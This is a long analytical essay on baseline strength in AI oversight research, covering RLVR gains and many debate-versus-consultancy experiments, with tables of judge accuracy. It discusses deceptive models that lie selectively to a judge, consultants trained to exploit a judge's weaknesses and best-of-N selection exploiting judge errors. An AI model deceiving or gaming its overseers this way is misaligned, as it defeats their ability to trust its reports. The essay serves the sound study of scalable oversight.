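A baseline can also score too low because of how researchers prompt it and grade its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers report how much the model's score rises, so the baseline is the same model before training. Suppose the baseline solves 64 of 100 problems, but the grading program can parse only 49 of its correct answers. Training that taught the model only the expected answer format would raise its score by 15 points.

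Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind in 2025. In most of them, the starting model scored well below the results reported by its developer or found in standardised tests. In several, the trained model also scored below those results. The likely causes of the low starting scores, all of which can be fixed without training, were the answer format, the way the software extracted answers, the sampling temperature, limits on answer length, and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

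One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even meaningless rewards improved a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a set of 500 problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 28.8. But *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49%, while other evaluations found about 64%. If the scores after training were right, the gains from a starting score of 64% would be roughly 6 and 14 points.

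The trained models might also have scored higher under better conditions, in which case more of the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out because they compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. Some of the official baseline scores also came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. Chandak and colleagues accept that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training should at least beat something as easy as adding examples to a prompt. Their evidence gives reason to doubt the size of the gains, but it does not show that the training taught the models nothing.

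Comparisons between types of reward are more reliable because they don't depend on the starting score. Correct rewards raised the score by 7.4 points more than random ones did, and by 12.4 more than rewards for using the right format. The claim that random rewards come close to correct ones therefore still holds for this model, but the idea that random rewards bring out better reasoning is much less certain. The effect often didn't appear in other families of models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link such conflicting results to how well a model already fits the task.

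Poor marking is one of several ways to underrate the starting model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many reported gains also mix real improvement with the effects of unequal evaluation budgets, test problems that leaked into the training data, and a greater tendency to guess. For example, a model that leaves 20 of 100 questions blank could score higher after training simply because it attempts all of them.

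## How strong are the baselines that debate has been measured against?

From 2023 to 2025, most of the evidence for judged debate came from comparing it with random consultancy. In the fields above, researchers could strengthen a baseline by giving it better settings. This helps random consultancy much less, because its rules limit its score by making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate's lead over baselines with other rules is smaller or absent.

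### A story the judge cannot read

The usual test is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers pick hard questions, which most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text but get right with unlimited time. They keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Only the debaters or the consultant can read the text, which is usually a science-fiction story. Software marks which of their quotations come from it.

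Direct question answering is a very weak baseline when judges can't read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges started 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Random consultancy is a better comparison here because, like debate, it gives judges quotations from the story.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) recount two experiments from 2022 in which short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested longer debates, which the judge could end at any time, with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of random consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so both procedures had the same space. The team began collecting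 debates in February 2023 but did not add the consultancy baseline until June. Judges may have had more practice by then, so the delay does not obviously favour debate.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the team found no difference between debate and consultancy. The team suggested that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing and deceiving, or that its prompt needed more work.

### How Khan and colleagues tuned each arm

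Khan and colleagues then found a large difference using language models as debaters and consultants. The table shows how often the judge was right.

| Procedure | Human judges | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Random consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Direct question answering | 60% | 48% |

Debate led consultancy by 10 points with human judges, the same margin as in the debates between people. The unaided human score is less certain than the others because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions rather than the main test's 47. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

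Debaters and consultants both used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. To make both persuasive, the team chose debater prompts by their Elo ratings in tournaments and consultant prompts by how often the judge accepted the consultant's answer.

Although both arms were treated similarly, the model judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did, because consultants with wrong answers gained the most. Tuning therefore made this baseline easier to beat, whereas in search and recommendation it made baselines harder to beat. That suits an experiment about what happens as models get better at persuasion, but it also means that a judge could do better than 54% with a single adviser.

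The number of rounds may also have lowered consultancy's accuracy. With model judges, accuracy in consultancy rose as the team added rounds, up to the maximum of six, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in debate stayed high. The main test used three rounds for both, so a longer consultancy might have narrowed the gap with debate.

Debate's lead with human judges does not seem to depend on one lucky configuration. During the pilot experiments, the team varied the prompts, word limits, models and amount of best-of-N selection, which the earliest pilot did not use. Debate beat consultancy whenever the team tested both, and the accuracy of human judges who only read the debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

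Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Compared with full debate, the model judge was more accurate when the debaters could only quote and less accurate when they could only argue. A judge who reads only quotations chosen by both sides would therefore have been a stronger baseline for full debate than either one in the table.

### Why random consultancy scores low

Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and *b* the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is

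*q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

A judge who always believes the consultant, without checking anything, has *a* = *b* = 1, so accuracy equals *q*. Random consultancy sets *q* to 0.5, so this judge scores 50% however much the consultant knows. Under open consultancy, the same judge scores 90% if the consultant is right 90% of the time.

A judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones would score 65% under random consultancy and 89% under open consultancy with the same consultant, who is right 90% of the time. If debate brought this judge to 80%, it would lead random consultancy by 15 points and trail open consultancy by 9. Debate and open consultancy would tie if the consultant were right 75% of the time.

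A judge that tends to agree makes random consultancy even weaker. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the answers are wrong, a judge that accepts 90% of them must accept at least 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy can't exceed (1 + 0.2)/2 = 60%, whatever the consultants write.

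Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating random consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who used random consultancy themselves, also call it a likely weak baseline.

The defence of assigning wrong answers is that they stand in for a deceptive model, the worst case of RLHF described earlier. On this view, a high score under open consultancy may reflect only the honesty of today's models. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A later model with a reason to deceive might not, so Sudhir and colleagues reject open consultancy as a baseline too.

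Both objections are sound, because the two baselines measure different things. Random consultancy tests whether a judge can resist a model that is often wrong or dishonest, while open consultancy tests whether someone using a current model would do better with a debate. But a deceptive model could lie only on the few questions that matter, rather than half the time, and a judge who always believed it would still have high average accuracy. To see whether a protocol protects against this, researchers need to report accuracy separately for the questions on which the model argues for a wrong answer.

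Kenton and colleagues did this when they compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and an opponent defends the other. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in consultancy. But judges in debate noticed far more often when the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer, and were somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one. Debate therefore reduced *b* but also somewhat reduced *a*, and with models that were usually right, the loss could outweigh the gain in the average.

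Assigned wrong answers may also be too easy to spot. In the same experiments, judges did worse when the consultant argued for a wrong answer it would have chosen itself than when the team assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because models choose wrong answers mostly on hard questions. Khan and colleagues also found that models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which helps the judge. Although random consultancy exaggerates how often current models are wrong, it may make their errors look easier to catch than they are.

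A stronger baseline was available before any of these experiments. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions, a procedure that Kenton and colleagues liken to open consultancy. Participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues called this a "trivial baseline strategy", but debate has often failed to outperform both the unaided judge and the answers of the model helping the judge.

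### Debate against a judge working alone

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct question answering on nine tasks. Three tasks involved a text hidden from the judge, five were text questions with nothing hidden, and one used images. The debaters were always copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the team tried four judges. Debate beat random consultancy on all three types of task, but its results against direct question answering were less consistent.

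| Judge | Hidden text | Text questions, nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no gain | debate worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (*p* = 0.037) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | debate better | debate worse | no significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

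GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges here, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing from debate. The one significant gain (*p* = 0.037) is modest evidence, since a result like that is more likely to occur by chance among several comparisons than in a single one.

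On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text directly. Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be either a clear win over direct question answering across tasks or accuracy matching that of a judge who reads the text, but they found neither.

This study used a simple direct baseline in which the judge saw the question and two answers, with no worked examples, and replied without written reasoning. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried a better-tuned version on ten benchmarks where no information was hidden from the judge. They prompted GPT-4 in four ways, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and took the best result on each benchmark. Debate beat this baseline only on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the debaters and the judge were the same model, so the debaters knew nothing that the judge didn't.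 In a separate test where the debaters were stronger than the judge, GPT-4's arguments did not help a Claude 2 judge on general-knowledge questions either.

Debate may have been undertuned in these comparisons as well, because the judges had little or no training in judging debates. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. A better judge could have used those arguments. In Khan and colleagues' reading test, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from human debates made it about as accurate a judge as Claude 2.1, which had been better than GPT-3.5 before the fine-tuning. But that test used hidden-text questions, so it does not show that a trained judge would gain from debate on mathematics or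 logic.

### Both sides without a debate

Unlike in random consultancy, the judge in a debate hears arguments for both answers, can compare them directly, and reads arguments from debaters who have seen each other's. Arnesen and colleagues designed two baselines to separate the effects of these differences. They call ordinary random consultancy "single consultancy", and in their version the judge asks no questions.

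In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant argue for each answer in a separate conversation, and the researchers average the judge's probabilities across the conversations. This cancels out a general tendency to agree with the consultant. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a consultant argue for it, but only 0.4 after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong answer. Single consultancy scores the conversations separately, so the judge is right once and wrong once. Ensembled consultancy averages the two probabilities to 0.6, so the judge gets the question right.

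In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and can compare their evidence. Neither consultant has seen the other's speeches, so they can't reply to each other.

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | arguments for both answers |
| Double consultancy | 75% | both arguments in one transcript |
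| Debate | 77% | replies, and training against an opponent |

Debate led single consultancy by 9 points, but 7 of those points appeared without any debate. Replies probably explain little of the remaining 2, because debates with one speech per side, which had no replies, led to equally accurate verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent may account for the rest. The 2 points are also uncertain, because a single accuracy score of about 75% on 433 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. However, using the same questions throughout and averaging over several versions of each model make the comparison more precise.

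The team also strengthened single consultancy by training the judge. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained to persuade it. After fine-tuning on verdicts from human judges, it accepted the fully trained consultant's answer only about half the time, which is how often the consultant was right. The judge's training may be one reason why single consultancy scored 68% here and 54% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but the consultants and questions also differed.

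The tuning was fairly even between debate and consultancy. The consultants and debaters both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and learned from speeches that had persuaded the judge. In the second round of training, the team tried a lower learning rate for both but kept it only for debate, because it did not help the consultants persuade the judge.

During this training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points in debate (*p* < 10⁻⁶) but did not rise reliably in any form of consultancy. But preliminary results from the same group had seemed to show that more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts in double consultancy almost exactly as they did in debate, and that the two procedures were equally accurate overall.

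The two experiments varied the models' skill in different ways, which helps reconcile their results. The preliminary experiment compared 16 model versions with different base models, training data and amounts of best-of-N selection. A more capable model can find better evidence, which helps the judge in either format. The later experiment followed one model through training, so any gain in skill came from learning to win over the judge. The preliminary debates also had only one round, but that probably matters less, since accuracy in the later experiment was no lower with one round.

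By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants used 70% fewer quotations, though that figure is noisy, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned to exploit the original judge's weaknesses. On this evidence, double consultancy is nearly as accurate as debate, and debate's more distinctive advantage is that training for persuasion did not undermine it.

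### Comparing honest and dishonest arguments

The agent score difference that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose, log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), can be calculated without deciding how often the consultant lies. It is positive exactly when ensembled consultancy would pick the right answer, and its size measures how much better the consultant scores by being honest than by lying.

The measure can be calculated even for a judge who hears no argument. If that judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right answer and 0.2 to the wrong one, a model gains by arguing for the answer the judge already favors, and the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.39. For their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, because a logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. Their formula simplifies to 2[*p*(true) − *p*(false)], so the highest possible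 score is 2.

They tested the protocols on school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge did far worse with consultancy than alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions caused no such drop. But the prompts also differed. The single-argument arm used the debaters' prompt, while the consultants had their own, which told them to answer the judge's questions with the sole goal of convincing it. Either the questions or the new prompt could explain the drop. Running consultancy with the debaters' prompt would have helped to separate the two explanations.

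Debate's lead over the unaided judge was much smaller. A score of *s* means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of (*s* + 2)/4 when the two probabilities add up to one, as they do for a judge working alone and in debates where both sides speak at once. The average was about 0.81 for the judge alone and 0.85 to 0.86 for these debates, a gain of 4 or 5 points. The experiment used only 100 questions and one judge model, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe it as a small demonstration. An accuracy of 81% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be mostly noise, even though testing every protocol on the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

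## How much of a judge's gain from debate comes from the debate itself?

A debate gives the judge an answer from a stronger model, an argument for it, a second model's opinion and replies from both sides. Removing these one at a time can show which ones help. Arnesen and colleagues found that, for questions about a story hidden from the judge, most of debate's lead over random consultancy came from hearing arguments for both answers. Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako have since tried the same approach on programming, logic and mathematics, where the judge sees the whole problem.

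### Solutions without arguments

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published an experiment in which models wrote their own solutions instead of defending assigned ones. GPT-5-mini argued before the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B argued before Qwen3-4B. The tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids, and programming problems from BigCodeBench+, the team's cleaned-up version of an existing benchmark. Some debates had two proposers, and others had one proposer and a critic. The judge ruled on each solution separately, so it could reject both. The baseline was open consultancy with the same number of proposers but no interaction between them.

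The team compared debate with consultancy on every combination of two tasks, two model families, two debate formats and two levels of selection, 16 in all. Judges were less accurate with debate in 11 of them, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Consultancy led in verdict accuracy at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions debate led by 18.4 points on a separate measure that scores the answers rather than the judge's verdicts.

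In another arm, judges saw only the proposed solutions, without any speeches. On the programming tasks, these judges were significantly more accurate than judges in either kind of debate (*p* < 0.001). On ARC-AGI, they matched the best of the other formats. So any gain judges made over answering alone came from seeing a strong model's solutions, and the arguments added nothing measurable.

Debate did the most harm when both proposers were wrong. On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge gave the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. It endorsed 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident sides answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

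But some of the solutions marked wrong may have been right. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) list BigCodeBench among the datasets they later dropped because of unreliable labels. In one task's specification, a date range includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten, and the judge accepted it, but it failed the test. The experiment would count that verdict as an error even though the judge had read the specification correctly.

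The team now attributes the 90% figure to faulty tests and specifications, not to a weakness of debate. A full audit of the original benchmark found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. The team had fixed some of these tasks before the February experiment, so it is unclear how many faults remained. The gap between 11% and 62% is therefore weak evidence that debate hides shared mistakes.

ARC-AGI does not have this problem, because a solution is right only if its grid matches the answer exactly. On these puzzles, whether debate or consultancy gave higher accuracy depended on how heavily the team selected among candidate speeches. In half of the comparisons, each model wrote four candidate speeches and submitted the one with the highest reward, while its solution stayed the same. With the GPT-5 models and one proposer, this selection raised accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1% and lowered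 it in consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%, which turned a 5.4-point lead for consultancy into a 5.1-point lead for debate.

Debate's relative gain was therefore 10.5 points, and with the Qwen models it was 8.8. On the programming tasks, the same change favoured consultancy by about two points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that selection helps debate more because its speeches vary more in quality than those in consultancy. This is similar to the earlier point that a method with a wide spread of scores gains more from the same number of tries. Both arms had equal budgets here, but which one won depended on the budget's size. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* reports gains of 20–40% with ten candidates, along with some cases in which selection exploited the judge's errors.

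### Adding one critique

The next study, published by Elasky and colleagues in May 2026, used stronger models and dropped the debates with two proposers. One model wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree. The study compared full debate with open consultancy and with two shorter formats. In one, the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals.

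Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairings of debater and judge, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The differences on the other two pairings were close to zero, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. In June, Elasky and colleagues added a mathematics task. The table shows macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models.

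| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
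| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals made almost no difference, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. In the three pairings that benefited in May, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of tasks. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where a model can learn to use them better, but this experiment did not include any training.

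The choice of baseline matters more. Debate beat consultancy on five of the eight rows, but in mathematics consultancy was worse than showing the judge the solution alone. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that the consultant's speeches made judges agree with wrong solutions. When the baseline is the solution alone, debate's gain in mathematics falls from 15.5 points to 4.9 with the larger Qwen models and disappears with the gpt-oss models. The three large gains in logic and code remain.

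These results are consistent with the February study, which used weaker judges. One of those judges, Qwen3-4B, also gained nothing from debate in the later experiments.

### When does a critique help?

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five original pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

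One programming task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's code rejected the request only if *s* was less than *n*. But the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the sum can't be less than 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge confirmed it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the code.

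A similar critique failed with the gpt-oss models. The critic correctly objected that the code gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The code had no special case for *n* = 0, but the judge listed one in a table of checks and then accepted the code with 99% confidence.

The team had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether judges had done their own checking. In the pairings where debate helped, judges had done so in 91–100% of correct verdicts after a full debate or a single critique. With the gpt-oss models, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and with the smaller Qwen models it fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified Claude's labels. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough on its own.

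Even judges that appear to check the critic may mostly be following it. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics make most of their mistakes on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues think judges are probably "just rubber stamping".

The team's counts of the critics' own verdicts support this. A judge who accepted every verdict would have scored about 0.90 with the Gemini models, 0.74 with Opus and 0.86 with the larger Qwen models on code. The real judges scored 0.90, 0.76 and 0.85 after reading one critique, so on these tasks they added little to what the critic already knew. A judge who relies on the critic can still improve reward labels if the critic is honest, but has little protection when the critic is wrong or deceptive. None of the formats showed the judge the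 critic's verdict without its reasons, which would have helped to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the second opinion.

### A simpler prompt improved the baseline

The judge's original prompt included four instructions: trace an example by hand, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The team had noticed that judges sometimes rejected a correct solution that both debaters had accepted, often because the judge had invented a counterexample. To fix this, they removed these instructions and reran the judge on the larger Qwen models' programming transcripts. They also tried a stronger judge, the same 122B model that had written the solutions and critiques.

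| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

With the 35B judge, the simpler prompt hardly changed debate's scores but raised those of consultancy, the baseline, by 8.2 points. Almost half of debate's original lead had therefore come from a prompt that worked poorly for consultancy. The team had been trying to fix a fault in debate, and they found the one in the baseline only because they reran consultancy too.

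It is unclear why the original prompt lowered scores so much. Elasky and colleagues say it made judges reject many more right solutions, but that can't fully explain the consultancy judge's lower score. With the original prompt, that judge rejected right solutions on only 3.5% of tasks and accepted wrong ones on 16.0%. Correcting all the mistaken rejections would have raised its score to about 0.73, still below the 0.774 it reached with the simpler prompt, so the simpler prompt must also have helped it catch wrong solutions.

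The team treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. That is reasonable for the two prompts it tried, since 7.3 is also the gap when each arm uses its better prompt, but a longer search might change the estimate again. The team told a reader that it had deliberately limited its prompt revisions to avoid overfitting. This reduces selection noise but does not ensure that every format has a prompt that suits it.

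The new, simpler prompt did not help every judge. With the gpt-oss models, it lowered all four scores by 2.4 to 6.9 points, partly because the judge more often returned a verdict that the software could not read. The team did not repeat the test on the ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, so two of the three large gains in the May study have not had this check.

### A second consultant

Full debate also used more computation than consultancy, taking about 60,000 tokens per task compared with 38,000 on programming tasks with the larger Qwen models. As a control, the team ran preliminary tests with two consultants, each writing and defending its own solution without seeing the other's. With the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, but the increase was not significant (*p* = 0.24). With the smaller ones, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (*p* = 0.003). The team did not run this control on ARC-AGI-2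 or with the gpt-oss models.

A second consultant uses about as much computation as a critic, but it writes a new solution instead of examining the existing one. The control therefore shows that more one-sided advocacy does not replace a critique. A second independent check by the judge might have been a closer substitute.

The single-critique format gives better evidence that computation does not explain debate's lead over consultancy. It used about 31,000 tokens per programming task, fewer than consultancy, yet scored 15 points higher with the original prompt. It was also cheaper on ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.13 per task against consultancy's $0.22 with the Gemini models, and $0.76 against $1.48 with Opus. But it cost more than showing the judge only the solution. The team could have matched the budgets by having the judge in that baseline assess each solution several times and taking a majority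 vote.

### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

Julian Michael, who co-wrote several of the earlier debate experiments, raised two objections in the comments on the June update. One was that F1 scores are higher for judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so it could score lower than debate even if both judges were guessing.

To test this, suppose half of the solutions are right and the judge says "correct" with probability *p*, whatever it reads. Its precision is 0.5 for both verdicts, and its recall is *p* for "correct" and 1 − *p* for "incorrect". The two F1 scores are

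F1(correct) = *p* / (*p* + 0.5) and F1(incorrect) = (1 − *p*) / (1.5 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.5, both per-class F1 scores are 0.50, so macro-F1 is 0.50. With *p* = 0.9, they are about 0.64 and 0.17, which average to about 0.40. Michael's figure of 0.18 for the judge with *p* = 0.9 is too low for macro-F1, but he was right that one guessing judge can beat another. Here the gap is about 10 points.

Elasky and colleagues replied that they had chosen macro-F1 because plain accuracy has the opposite bias when most solutions are right. They accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge says "correct" and calculated the size of this effect for the larger Qwen models on code. The judge said "correct" 79.0% of the time in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart, whereas the measured gap was 14 points.

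They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions accepted plus the share of wrong solutions rejected, minus one. A judge that guesses scores zero on average, however often it says "correct". Balanced accuracy is the average of the same two shares, or (J + 1)/2, so a guessing judge averages 0.5. The table shows debate's lead over consultancy in the five cases where the lead was significant.

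| Task and debater | Macro-F1 (points) | Balanced accuracy (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Debate still leads on every measure, so its advantage doesn't depend on using macro-F1. But Michael's concern seems justified for the Qwen models in mathematics, where the lead shrinks from 15.5 points to 6.3 when measured by balanced accuracy. Much of the 15.5-point lead probably comes from how readily the consultancy judge answered "correct".

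On code, the gain in plain accuracy is smaller because about 74% of the solutions were right and debate mainly helped with the rest. The judge accepted about 61% of wrong solutions after consultancy and 33% after debate, while the rate at which it accepted right solutions hardly changed. The 7.6-point gain in accuracy matters if the goal is the most correct verdicts, but for training, the fall in rewards for wrong solutions may matter more.

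Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had argued earlier that accuracy is also an uneven measure, because it is equivalent to their agent score difference in a debate with simultaneous turns but not in consultancy. Ranking debate and consultancy by accuracy therefore does not show which gives a model the stronger incentive to tell the truth.

### A debate or a scaffolded grader?

Michael also objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grader model with prompts, extra model calls and added roles built around it. In the original proposal for debate, two models compete, but in this protocol the critic can agree with the proposer, and neither model is trained to win. Michael thinks scalable oversight research should test the adversarial version, even if open consultancy is a more realistic baseline in some respects.

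Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is not adversarial. They let the critic choose its side, as Zachary Kenton had suggested, to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They plan to test both the adversarial game and a mixed one in training, in which the two models get opposite rewards when they disagree, no reward when they agree and are right, and a penalty when they agree and are wrong.

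The experiments support Michael's description. Removing the rebuttals, the only part in which the two sides answer each other, barely affected judges' performance, and judges did about as well as they would have by accepting the critic's verdict. The May and June results are therefore good evidence that a second look by a capable model improves a weak judge's labels on some tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether competition between models makes lies harder to defend.

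### Human and model judges

The judges in the experiments above were all language models. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared people and models as judges on questions about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each question paired a true statement with a plausible false one. Judges chose between the statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

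| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people (*p* = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.044) were significant, as was the loss for Gemma. The debates probably helped people, since 19 of them changed from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. People started below 50%, so they could also have improved just by guessing again, but if those 23 had been guessing, the expected split would have been about 14 to 9.

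The baseline was random consultancy, in which 80 other people questioned a consultant with an assigned side. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The change in accuracy was 18.8 points better with debate (standard error roughly 9 points). This is moderate evidence that debate helped more than random consultancy. The experiment did not test open consultancy or a single critique with people, so it does not show how debate would compare with either.

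The difference between people and models may come more from what they knew than from how they reason. Most of the models already knew the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and more room to lower it. To make the models' starting point more like that of the human judges, the team used system prompts to give half of the model judges a false belief about each subject. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but it did not significantly help Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

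An implanted belief is a poor substitute for a real one, because the prompt told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have just been following instructions. The questions were also short and factual, and no subject expert had checked the statements.

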